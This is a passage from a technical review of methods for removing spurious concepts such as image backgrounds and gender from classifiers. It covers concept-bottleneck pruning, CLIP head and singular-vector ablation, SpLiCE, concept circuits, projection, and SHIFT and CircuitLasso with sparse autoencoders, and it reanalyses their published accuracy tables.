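| HCBM, unedited | 99.6% | 58.0% | 34.9% | 89.3% | 70.4% |
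| HCBM, background deleted | 100% | 97.7% | 11.7% | 36.1% | 61.4% |
| HCBM, retrained on bird concepts | 98.9% | 68.1% | 41.3% | 82.7% | 72.7% |

Bénard and colleagues describe the linear model after deletion as a trivial predictor with no signal left to tell the classes apart, but the group figures don't fit that description. A model that always gave the same answer would score 100% on both groups of one class and 0% on both groups of the other. The printed figures instead match a model that sorts pictures perfectly by background, which is hardly possible once the background concepts are gone. The most likely explanation is a reporting error, since swapping two of the entries would give the figures for a model that predicts a single class. The overall score of 50.0% is consistent with either model.

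Such a collapse could happen because the intercepts no longer suit the remaining weights, because the bird concepts carry too little information, or because the weights on the bird concepts are wrong, since training set them while correlated background concepts were available. Retraining the linear model on the same bird concepts brought it to 71.6%, better than the unedited model, so the concepts did carry enough information. The problem must therefore have been in the weights or the intercepts, but one can't tell which from a row of zeros and hundreds.

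The HCBM's accuracies allow a rough estimate of how well it still separates the two kinds of bird after deletion. If the waterbird output minus the landbird output follows a bell curve of the same width in every group, each group's accuracy gives the distance of its average from the decision threshold. After deletion, the HCBM recognised 36.1% of waterbirds over water, which puts their average 0.36 standard deviations on the landbird side. It recognised 97.7% of landbirds over water, which puts their average 2.00 standard deviations on the same side. The two averages are therefore still 1.64 standard deviations apart, but the threshold is in the wrong place because both fall on the landbird side.

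The next table gives the results of this calculation for all three versions of the HCBM. The last column shows the worst-group accuracy each version would reach with the best possible constant added to one class's output.

| HCBM | Gap between waterbirds and landbirds over water | Gap between waterbirds over water and over land | Worst group, reported | Worst group with the best constant (estimate) |
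|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.44 | 1.63 | 34.9% | 46% |
| Background deleted | 1.64 | 0.83 | 11.7% | 66% |
| Retrained on bird concepts | 1.41 | 1.16 | 41.3% | 55% |

On this estimate, deletion halved the effect of the background without reducing the model's ability to tell the birds apart. Worst-group accuracy fell only because the threshold no longer suited the outputs, so bad calibration explains the drop better than lost signal does. Bénard and colleagues also attribute the HCBM's result to bad calibration. The remaining background effect came from correlated concepts, because the bird concepts' scores must still have carried some information about water. Retraining raised that effect from 0.83 to 1.16, a milder form of what happened when "bamboo" replaced "forest".

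All of this is untested conjecture. The estimate depends on the assumed bell curves, particularly for groups with accuracies near 100%. It also uses a constant chosen from the test results, and a correction based on source averages might produce a worse one. There is less evidence about the linear models. The CelebA result also suggests a displaced threshold, but weights with the wrong sign would push accuracy below chance too. The two-score example showed that correlated concepts can produce such weights.

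A displaced threshold could also help explain why removal did little harm to PIP-Net. Unlike CLIP similarity scores, PIP-Net's units are mostly close to zero on pictures that lack their patch, so deleting a unit changes little on those pictures. Enouen and Galhotra instead suggest that the PCBM relied on the dominant shortcut and neglected other concepts because its concept list was short.

### A model that tolerated deletion

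Kazmierczak and colleagues report a much better result for deletion without retraining in CHOQOLATE, the model that combines concept scores in a few nodes. They trained it on Waterbirds with 48 concepts about birds and nine about the background, such as "sea", "grass" and "sky". For CelebA, they used 35 core concepts and 12 tied to gender, such as "lipstick" and "beard". They deleted the spurious concepts after training and compared the resulting model with one that had never had them. They also compared it with Group-DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training picture.

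| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOQOLATE, unedited | 84.6% | 46.5 ± 2.9% | 89.2% | 23.9 ± 2.7% |
| Spurious concepts deleted after training | 89.5% | 68.3 ± 10.1% | 92.4% | 37.8 ± 12.0% |
| Spurious concepts excluded before training | 88.4% | 60.3 ± 3.5% | 91.8% | 32.2 ± 1.5% |
| Group-DRO | 82.1% | 67.3 ± 9.5% | 85.5% | 47.2 ± 3.2% |

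Deletion raised both average and worst-group accuracy on both datasets. It also did at least as well as excluding the concepts beforehand, though Kazmierczak and colleagues call the two comparable because the spreads are wide. Two methods that correct CLIP's embedding space for spurious directions reached 58.8% and 64.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, and 32.0% and 11.4% on the worst CelebA group. Deletion beat both, but its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 38%, so it still mislabeled most of that group.

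The edit needs no group labels, and Kazmierczak and colleagues present it as annotation-free. But they took the list of spurious concepts from each dataset's definition, so the edit used better information than the students or GPT-3.5 had.

Rescaling the remaining weights after each deletion probably helps keep the outputs balanced. For example, suppose a node has weights of 0.2 on "lake", 0.5 on "webbed feet" and 0.3 on "long neck". A bird over water scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on these, so the node's output is 0.63. The same bird over land scores only 0.1 for "lake", which lowers the output to 0.47. Deleting "lake" without rescaling would give 0.45 for both pictures, which is below either original value. Rescaling the other two weights to total 1 gives 0.56 for both, which is between the original values. The output is still a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1, and because no weight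 can be negative, a core concept can't count against its own class.

The share of the model that an edit deletes may also matter. Nine of CHOQOLATE's 57 Waterbirds concepts were spurious, compared with six of the ten that the HCBM used for each class. Deleting many small weights need not ruin a model. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a concept bottleneck for a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears over its usual background. After fitting the linear layer, it sets all but the five largest weights for each class to zero, and the resulting model still scores 82.8%.

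Kazmierczak and colleagues offer two other reasons why deleting concepts after training might work better than leaving them out from the start. Training on more concepts may produce better-organised nodes, and deletion may add an implicit negative signal that suppresses unwanted patterns. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the edit, which sets some weights to zero and scales up the rest. They also did not delete the same nine concepts from a linear PCBM fitted on the same 57, so the good result could be due as much to the choice of concepts as to the way CHOQOLATE combines them.

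## Removing concepts inside image encoders

Most image classifiers have no concept layer, so there is no concept weight to prune. An editor can instead split the encoder's output into parts, work out what each part represents, and ablate those tied to the spurious concept. This is easiest in a vision transformer, whose output is a sum. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches, and a block called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. Every head and MLP adds its result to a running total, so the embedding is

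f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ(x)

where cⱼ(x) is the direct contribution of part j. A part can also act indirectly, because later layers read the running total.

CLIP can classify pictures without any further training, by choosing the class whose text description has the embedding most similar to the picture's. With unit-length text embeddings t_w for "waterbird" and t_l for "landbird", it answers "waterbird" when

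Σⱼ ⟨cⱼ(x), t_w − t_l⟩ > 0

Each part therefore adds its own amount to the decision. This classifier has not been trained on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background comes from the web images used to train CLIP.

### Attention heads named by text

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) first tested which parts of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder affect its accuracy. They replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, which lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Doing the same to every attention layer before the last four also made little difference, so they only had to label the 64 attention heads in those last four layers.

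Their naming procedure, TextSpan, starts with 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It runs a set of pictures through the encoder and finds the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output. It then removes that direction from the head's outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. The top descriptions for one head included "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while those for another included "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior" and "Tranquil boating on a lake".

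Gandelsman and colleagues read these lists to identify the heads associated with geography or setting, then ablated those heads' direct contributions. The table shows the percentage accuracy on each Waterbirds group before and after the edit for three sizes of CLIP.

| Model | Landbird over land | Landbird over water | Waterbird over land | Waterbird over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 86.1 → 80.5 |
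| ViT-L/14 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 93.1 → 92.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 69.8 → 62.3 |

Accuracy rose in both groups where the background is misleading. It changed much less, and sometimes fell, in the groups where the background helps. These results are what one would expect if the edit removed information about the background.

Worst-group accuracy is a noisy measure of how much of a spurious concept an edit removes, because the best of several arbitrary edits can raise it substantially. As a baseline, Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result, which raised worst-group accuracy on ViT-L/14 from 47.7% to 57.7%.

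The gains also depend heavily on where each model's decision threshold lies. We can estimate this with the bell-curve calculation used earlier for the HCBM, which converts each group's accuracy into a distance from the threshold. The background effect below is the average distance, in standard deviations, between pictures of the same kind of bird over water and over land.

| Model | Background effect | Worst group, reported | Worst group with the best constant (estimate) |
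|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.31 → 0.68 | 45.6% → 57.5% | 55% → 70% |
| ViT-L/14 | 1.37 → 0.84 | 47.7% → 72.9% | 57% → 75% |
| ViT-H/14 | 1.05 → 0.68 | 37.2% → 43.3% | 55% → 69% |

On this estimate, the edit worked about equally well on all three models. The reported gain on ViT-H/14 is only 6 points because that model was already biased towards "landbird", and the edit increased that bias. But between half and two thirds of the background effect remained in each model, even though Gandelsman and colleagues had ablated every head they associated with location.

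### Directions within a head

Ablating a whole head also removes anything else it contributes. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore split each head further. Their method, SITH, uses the fact that a head does two separate jobs. Its attention weights determine which patches it reads, and a fixed matrix determines what it copies from them. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, turns the head's output into

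Σᵢ σᵢ ⟨a, uᵢ⟩ vᵢ

Here a is the attention-weighted average of the patches, uᵢ is a direction the head reads, vᵢ is the direction it writes in response, and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength. Each head in ViT-L/14 has 64 of these pairs, so the last four layers have 4,096 in total.

SITH names an output direction vᵢ by approximating it with a non-negative combination of a few text embeddings from ConceptNet. It adds one concept at a time, favouring concepts that account for the part of vᵢ still unexplained and that resemble those already chosen. For example, SITH describes one direction of a head that Gandelsman and colleagues had labelled "geo-locations" with "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island".

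Gentile and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini rate how closely each of the 4,096 descriptions was related to background or location, from 1 to 5, because reading them by hand would take too long. They set the singular value to zero for every direction whose description scored 3 or higher. This changes the head's weights, so later layers also receive the edited output.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1% on average. Gentile and colleagues repeated the head ablation on the same model, replacing the heads' outputs with zeros, and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.0%. The finer edit was therefore 2.6 points better under matching conditions. This small lead may be partly due to how the components were chosen, since a language model rated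 the directions whereas people had labelled the heads.

### Encoders trained without text

Researchers can use text to describe the parts of CLIP because CLIP embeds images and text in the same space. Many other encoders are trained on images alone, or on images with class labels. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to five of these encoders.

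The method traces the encoder's computation backwards to split its output into contributions from the encoder's parts. It then uses unlabeled ImageNet pictures to train one linear map per contribution, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions more than others could make a minor feature of a part look like its main one.

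Balasubramanian and colleagues found that a part rarely matches a single feature, so they scored each part for every feature instead of giving it one label. To score parts for "location", they took the text embeddings of words such as "sea", "forest" and "city", and measured how closely each part's contribution tracked the image's whole embedding within the space those words span. They then ablated the ten parts that scored high for location but not for birds. They tested this on a new version of Waterbirds, made without background photographs that already contained birds.

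| Encoder | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Share of worst-group errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 50.7% | 74.4% | 48% |
| DeiT | 73.3% | 81.5% | 31% |
| DINO | 80.0% | 91.1% | 56% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 33% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 87.1% | 22% |
| MaxViT | 77.7% | 81.4% | 17% |

Every encoder improved, and average accuracy over the groups also rose. The edit removed the smallest share of errors in Swin and MaxViT. One reason may be that these larger models have 134 and 156 parts, compared with 65 in DeiT and the two DINO models, so ten parts are a smaller fraction of the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that individual parts in Swin and MaxViT respond only weakly to any feature, although several together can represent it well.

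For CLIP ViT-B/16, the gain was 23.7 points here and 11.9 points in the experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues. The two experiments used different pictures and chose the parts differently, so the gap doesn't show that scoring parts is better than naming them.

### Whether the averages contain target data

Methods may also differ in the value that replaces an ablated part. Replacing a contribution with its average c̄ⱼ rather than zero adds the same constant, ⟨c̄ⱼ, t_w − t_l⟩, to the decision score of every image, so choosing between the two amounts to choosing a threshold.

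The choice of pictures to average over matters for the same reason. Suppose the location heads add 1 to the waterbird side of the decision for every picture over water and subtract 1 for every picture over land. In the Waterbirds test set, the two backgrounds are equally common, so the average is 0. In the training set, 74.1% of the pictures show land, so the average is 0.259 − 0.741 = −0.48. The training average would therefore push every picture towards "landbird". The test average avoids this, but only because it reflects how common each background is in the target domain.

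Balasubramanian and colleagues state that they averaged over the Waterbirds dataset. If that included test pictures, the edit used unlabelled target data, which this kind of correction is supposed to avoid. Gandelsman and colleagues took averages from ImageNet when they compared layers, but they don't specify which pictures they used for Waterbirds. They describe replacing the heads with averages in the main text but with zeros in an appendix.

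SITH needs no target-domain data. It sets singular values to zero, and the only images it uses are a general web collection, whose average embedding helps with the naming. When head ablation was rerun with zeros instead of averages from the target, it gained 20 points on ViT-L/14, compared with 25 in the original experiment, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on those averages.

### Sparse concept coefficients

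An editor can also leave the encoder alone and take its finished embedding apart. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rewrite a CLIP embedding z as a short list of words with non-negative coefficients w. They choose the coefficients that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σᵢ wᵢ

The columns of C are the text embeddings of 15,000 common words and two-word phrases, and the penalty λ is large enough that only about 5 to 20 coefficients are nonzero. Before fitting, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from z and the average text embedding from the columns, because CLIP places images and text in different regions of its embedding space. To remove a concept, they set its coefficient to zero and rebuild the embedding from the remaining concepts.

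SpLiCE's coefficients differ from a PCBM's scores because they are fitted together. With the earlier vectors, (1, 0) for "dog" and (0.8, 0.6) for "cat", a PCBM gives a picture with embedding (2, 0) a dog score of 2 and a cat score of 1.6. SpLiCE gives the same picture a dog coefficient of 2 − λ and a cat coefficient of exactly 0, because the dog vector already accounts for the picture. Removing the dog coefficient therefore leaves no information about the dog in the cat coefficient.

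Overlapping words can still make a concept hard to remove when the vocabulary is this large. A wooded background may appear as "forest" in one picture and "bamboo" in another, so the editor has to remove all the related words. The rebuilt embedding also loses whatever the words don't describe, much as a PCBM without a residual predictor does.

Bhalla and colleagues tested removal on CelebA by deleting the concept of glasses. CLIP's accuracy at detecting glasses was 91% with the original embedding, 88% with the rebuilt one and 69% after the deletion. Its accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. With a linear classifier trained on the coefficients, accuracy fell from 88% to 59% for glasses and from 89% to 85% for gender. The deletion therefore mostly affected glasses. This test measures how well the edit erases a concept that the classifier is supposed to detect, not whether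 erasing a spurious concept makes another classifier more accurate.

### Learned features and concept circuits

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) compares SpLiCE with other methods on Waterbirds. It also tests sparse autoencoders, which re-express one layer's activity as a combination of thousands of learned features, with only a few active at a time. The features start out unnamed, but a person can interpret one by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

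Chen and colleagues' own method uses a cross-layer transcoder. It also learns sparse features, but it trains them to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks in the same layer and all later ones. This makes it possible to follow how a feature in one layer affects features further on. For a given picture, the influence of feature s on feature t is

aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

where aₛ and aₜ are the two features' activations. Keeping only the features and links that most affect the prediction gives a concept circuit. For a picture of a school bus, the circuit ran from colours and textures, through wheels and windows, to "school bus".

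Their Waterbirds experiment uses a linear classifier trained on CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings. They extract one circuit from training pictures with water backgrounds and another from those with land backgrounds. They keep the features that appear in both circuits, reasoning that these identify the bird, and replace the others with their average values. This requires sorting the training pictures by background, but not naming the background features.

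| Edit | Landbirds over land | Waterbirds over land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| SpLiCE, land concepts removed by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder (a variant) | 97% | 56% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |

These results are comparable because they use the same model and test, and the circuits gave the highest accuracy on the worst group. But both groups in the table have land backgrounds. Removing evidence of land should move all these pictures towards "waterbird", and so would adding a constant to the waterbird output. By the bell-curve estimate, a constant that lowered accuracy on landbirds by the same 3 points would raise accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to about 64%. Because the published figures are rounded, that estimate could be anywhere from 58% to 70%. The circuits probably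 did somewhat better than a constant would, but confirming this would require results for the two groups over water.

The random edit shifted the threshold so far toward "landbird" that the model classified 100% of the landbirds correctly but only 22% of the waterbirds.

Chen and colleagues' method for separating bird features from background features also depends on the training data. About 85% of the Waterbirds training pictures with water show a waterbird, and 98% of those with land show a landbird. A feature that responds to any bird will appear in both circuits, but a feature for webbed feet may appear only in the water circuit, and the edit would then delete it as background. The improvement suggests that enough evidence about the birds survived. The same procedure could not separate tables from dogs in the table(dog) pictures, where every table appears with a dog.

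The next table gives the main Waterbirds results and their set-ups. The before and after figures can be compared within a row, but generally not between rows.

| What the edit removes | Model | Classifier or test set | Worst group reported, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (Gandelsman and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Text descriptions | 47.7% → 72.9% |
| Singular vectors (Gentile and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Text descriptions | 47.9% → 70.6% |
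| Ten scored parts (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | New version of Waterbirds | 50.7% → 74.4% |
| SpLiCE coefficients (Chen and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Linear layer, land pictures only | 48% → 60% |
| Circuit features (Chen and colleagues) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Linear layer, land pictures only | 48% → 71% |

### Finding the concept without naming it

All these Waterbirds edits start with a person deciding that the background is the problem, and even the circuit edit needs training pictures sorted by background. Chen and colleagues also propose a way to find spurious concepts automatically, using the transcoder's weights, which show how strongly one feature generally drives another. For each class, they take the feature that most affects the class output and look for earlier features that drive it strongly. An earlier feature counts as spurious if it is rarely active alongside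 that feature in varied pictures of the class, and as causal if it is often active in them.

Applied to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, using class pictures from three collections, the method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds. Earlier research had identified both as spurious. Two illustrative classes aren't enough to estimate how often the method would flag a useful concept or miss a harmful one.

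The method also needs pictures in which the correlation is weak. If every table had a dog beside it, "dog" would have both a strong connection and frequent joint activity, and the method would label it causal. Including pictures of tables without dogs solves this, but it also provides some of the target-domain knowledge that a person would otherwise supply.

### Projecting out a concept vector

The edits to heads and features remove whatever the chosen part contributes. Projection instead removes one direction from the whole embedding, whichever parts produced it. With c as the concept vector and f̄ as the average embedding of pictures without the concept, the edit is

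f ← f − (⟨f − f̄, c⟩ / ‖c‖²) c

This sets every picture's component along c to the value typical of pictures without the concept. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) works this way. It usually targets image artefacts, such as a watermark or a coloured plaster beside a skin lesion, and can act on an inner layer as well as on the final embedding. LEACE, described earlier, is a related but more careful method, which guarantees that linear classifiers cannot detect the concept.

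Projection can damage any concept whose vector overlaps with the one removed. Suppose the average f̄ has no component along "dog". A cat picture with embedding (0.8, 0.6) has a cat score of 1. Projecting out "dog" changes the embedding to (0, 0.6) and lowers the cat score to 0.36, even though the picture contains no dog.

Reactive model correction, the successor to P-ClArC, reduces this damage by applying the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the model detects the artefact or predicts a particular class. In the example, the cat picture has a dog score of 0.8, so a projection applied only when the dog score is above 1 leaves it unchanged.

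The condition doesn't help when both concepts are present. A picture with a strong dog and a cat might have the embedding 2 × (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (2.8, 0.6). Its dog score is 2.8, so the projection applies and again leaves (0, 0.6), with a cat score of 0.36. SpLiCE would handle this picture better. If we ignore its penalty, it finds coefficients of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", and deleting the first leaves (0.8, 0.6), which has a cat score of 1. This requires the vocabulary to contain an accurate vector for each concept, whereas projection needs only the vector it removes.

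Vectors for spurious concepts are especially likely to overlap with features of the class, because the concepts and the class occur together in the training data. An artefact's vector may partly encode malignancy, just as a "dog" vector may partly encode furniture. Projecting out the artefact's vector would then also remove evidence that a doctor would want the classifier to use.

### Concepts encoded in more than one place

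An encoder may represent the same background in many heads and layers, so removing the most obvious of these representations leaves others in place. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many parts encode the same feature, particularly in models trained on ImageNet. When they ablated whole layers one after another, starting from the last, the accuracy of these models declined gradually and reached zero only after more than half the layers were gone. In MaxViT, removing the last four layers had almost no effect. CLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on other data, lost their accuracy after only a few layers were removed.

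Chen and colleagues saw a similar difference between models. For 50 ImageNet classes, they ablated the ten features ranked most important in their circuits. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP, but only from 76% to 62% in DINO. DINO may have had other features that could support the same answer. The transcoder may also have described DINO less accurately.

On ViT-B/16, ablating location heads almost eliminated the background's effect on waterbirds. The model then recognised 80.5% of them over water and 81.6% over land. But it still recognised 94.3% of landbirds over land and only 57.5% over water. Some of the remaining effect may come from MLPs, earlier layers or heads not marked as location heads. The ablation also left indirect effects in place, so a later head could still use information from a location head.

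Some heads also mix the background with the object. TextSpan's descriptions for one head in ViT-L/14 include both "Submerged underwater scene" and "Wildlife in their natural habitat", and another head's list has "An image with dogs" next to "Serene waterfront scene". Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many heads have no single clear role. Ablating a mixed head may remove evidence about the animal, but keeping it retains some of the background. Singular vectors can separate the background from the animal only if the head writes them in different directions.

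Removal can achieve little when a concept is more diffuse, as in a safety experiment by Gentile and colleagues. They edited CLIP's image encoder to suppress directions related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, setting the strongest matches to zero and reversing the weaker ones. They then gave the model unsafe queries and measured how often the matching safe item appeared among the first ten results. The rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Both gains are under 2 points, compared with 23 points for the same technique on Waterbirds. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, though it started from a different version of CLIP. Gentile and colleagues left CLIP's text encoder unchanged, which may explain part of the shortfall.

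## Removing concepts from text classifiers

The Waterbirds training set contains 240 pictures in which the background doesn't match the type of bird. The Bias in Bios experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* has no such counterexamples, because every professor in its training set is a man and every nurse is a woman. The labels therefore fit profession and gender equally well, and don't show which one the researchers wanted the classifier to learn.

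On the balanced test set, a classifier that goes by gender alone gets half of the biographies right.

SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) is a proposed method for correcting the classifier. It is based on Gandelsman and colleagues' ablations of attention heads in CLIP, but it removes much smaller parts.

### SHIFT step by step

The researchers first train the classifier that needs correcting. They run each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, take the activations near the end of the network, and average them over all the words. They then fit a linear classifier to these averages, keeping the language model fixed.

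Next, sparse autoencoders split the model's activations into features, as in the image encoders. There is one autoencoder for the output of each attention layer and each MLP, and one for the running total after each layer. All of them learn from general text, not from the biographies. Each autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active the feature is, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of the activation that the features don't reproduce. The error accounts for 1–15% of the variation in the activations.

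The third step is to find the features that affect the classifier's decisions. The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every feature, so the researchers estimate it from the slope of the loss. Suppose a feature has a value of 2 in a nurse's biography, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of the feature. Setting it to zero should then raise the loss by about 0.6. The slope may change as the feature approaches zero, so they measure it at ten points along the way. They sum the effects over the words in each biography, then average across biographies. In this experiment, 67 features had an effect above the researchers' threshold.

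The researchers then judged each of these features by hand, looking at the passages of general text that activated it most and the words whose predicted probability changed most when it was removed. One feature responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

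The edit sets those 55 features to zero and leaves the rest of each activation unchanged. As an optional last step, the researchers refit the linear classifier on the edited activations, using the same one-sided biographies.

SHIFT therefore uses no labelled biographies that break the pattern. The missing information comes from the person, who knows the task is to recognise professions.

### How well it worked

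The researchers compared SHIFT with several other methods, including the oracle trained on the balanced set and two "skylines", which are ablations that use labels from the balanced set to decide what to remove. The feature skyline removes the 55 features in the circuit that contribute most to predicting gender, and the neuron skyline does the same with 55 neurons.

Concept bottleneck probing (CBP) takes the opposite approach to SHIFT by specifying the core concepts to use. It scores each biography against 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "dissertation", and fits a classifier on those scores alone.

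The first three columns of figures give published accuracies on the balanced set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender (with "professor" counted as male), so 50% is ideal. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, because a correct answer on profession always matches gender in biographies that fit the training pattern and never does in those that break it.

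| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Biographies that fit the pattern (calculated) | Biographies that break it (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| CBP | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
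| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

Ablation alone raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses by 60 points and lowered it by about 7 points on the other two groups. Retraining recovered some of that loss and brought overall accuracy to the oracle's level.

It is a little surprising that retraining helped, because gender still predicts profession in the training data. When Enouen and Galhotra refitted their image classifiers in the ordinary way, the classifiers began relying on new background concepts in place of the deleted ones. The same could have happened here, since the researchers inspected only 67 of many thousands of features. The most likely reason it didn't is that the ablation removed most of the gender signal from the activations, which left profession easier to learn than gender.

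SHIFT matched the feature skyline on profession accuracy, which suggests that the human judgements were about as useful as gender labels. SHIFT also appears to do much better on the worst group, but the skyline's figures are inconsistent. If the two groups that break the pattern average 84.2% and one of them scores 62.9%, the other would have to score 105.5%. Either one figure is wrong or they come from different sets of biographies.

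The neuron comparison is also limited because the neuron skyline removed only 55 neurons. That is probably a much smaller edit than removing 55 features, so the result doesn't show that removing a larger set of neurons would fail. On a grammar task in the same work, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Features are still easier to interpret, which is a good reason to prefer them when a person has to judge them. Raters gave the most important features for the classification task an average interpretability score of 82 out of 100, compared with 36 for the most important neurons. The researchers gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could not tell what the neurons responded to.

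### From a correction to a test of autoencoders

If an autoencoder keeps gender and profession in separate features, removing the gender features should leave the evidence about profession intact. SHIFT can therefore be used to test the autoencoder, but only if nobody has to interpret the features by hand each time.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the procedure in two ways. In one, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the person. It is given five passages that activate a feature and five words that the feature promotes, and it rates how strongly the feature relates to each concept. After some adjustment of the prompt, its ratings agreed moderately with human ratings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession.

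The other version has no judge. It trains a second linear classifier to predict gender and gives each feature the score

(d · p) × (ā₁ − ā₀)

where d is the feature's direction, p is the weight vector of the gender classifier, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activity in women's and men's biographies. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 for women and 0.1 for men, and each unit raises the gender output by 2. Its score is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. The test removes the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.

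*SAEBench* adopted the version without a judge in 2025, under the name "spurious correlation removal". It reports the share of the gap closed, and its description includes no retraining. This makes the test quick and repeatable, but the test requires data that SHIFT was designed to work without. The gender classifier needs gender labels, and it can't learn to separate gender from profession unless some of its training biographies break the pattern. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, choosing features this way corresponds to the feature skyline. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder separates the two concepts, but not that a person could have found the right features without labels.

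Karvonen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across autoencoders between scores with and without the language-model filter. Dropping the filter therefore doesn't change the ranking of autoencoders very much, but it could still change which features the test removes.

The automated test covers more cases than the original experiment. It uses four pairs of professions, including surgeons and psychologists, with gender as the spurious concept, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with whether the review is positive as the spurious concept. *SAEBench* applied the test to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, usually removing 20 features.

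On Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the best type was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features at the same time. It had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M. For most other types, scores fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that large autoencoders split a concept into fragments. One feature for "female" might become separate features for "she", "née" and various first names, so removing 20 features covers less of the concept. Scores also declined when the researchers varied the number of features removed, so the fixed limit of 20 can't be the whole explanation.

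When SHIFT is used to correct a classifier, a larger autoencoder can make each feature easier to understand but the whole concept harder to remove.

### Larger models and CircuitLasso

CircuitLasso, the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, finds the important features with less computation. For the biographies, it takes the autoencoder features at a single layer, averages each one over the words, and fits a sparse linear classifier to the averages. A person then picks out the gender-related features among those with the largest weights, and the edit sets their values to zero.

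This is very close to pruning a PCBM. Setting a feature's value to zero has the same effect as setting its concept weight to zero for both classes. The main difference is that the concepts come from an autoencoder, so a person has to name them afterwards.

The table gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy. Gemma-2-9B has about nine billion parameters.

| Method | Refitted after removal? | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
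|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | No | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | No | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| SHIFT-retrain | Yes | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso-retrain | Yes | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |
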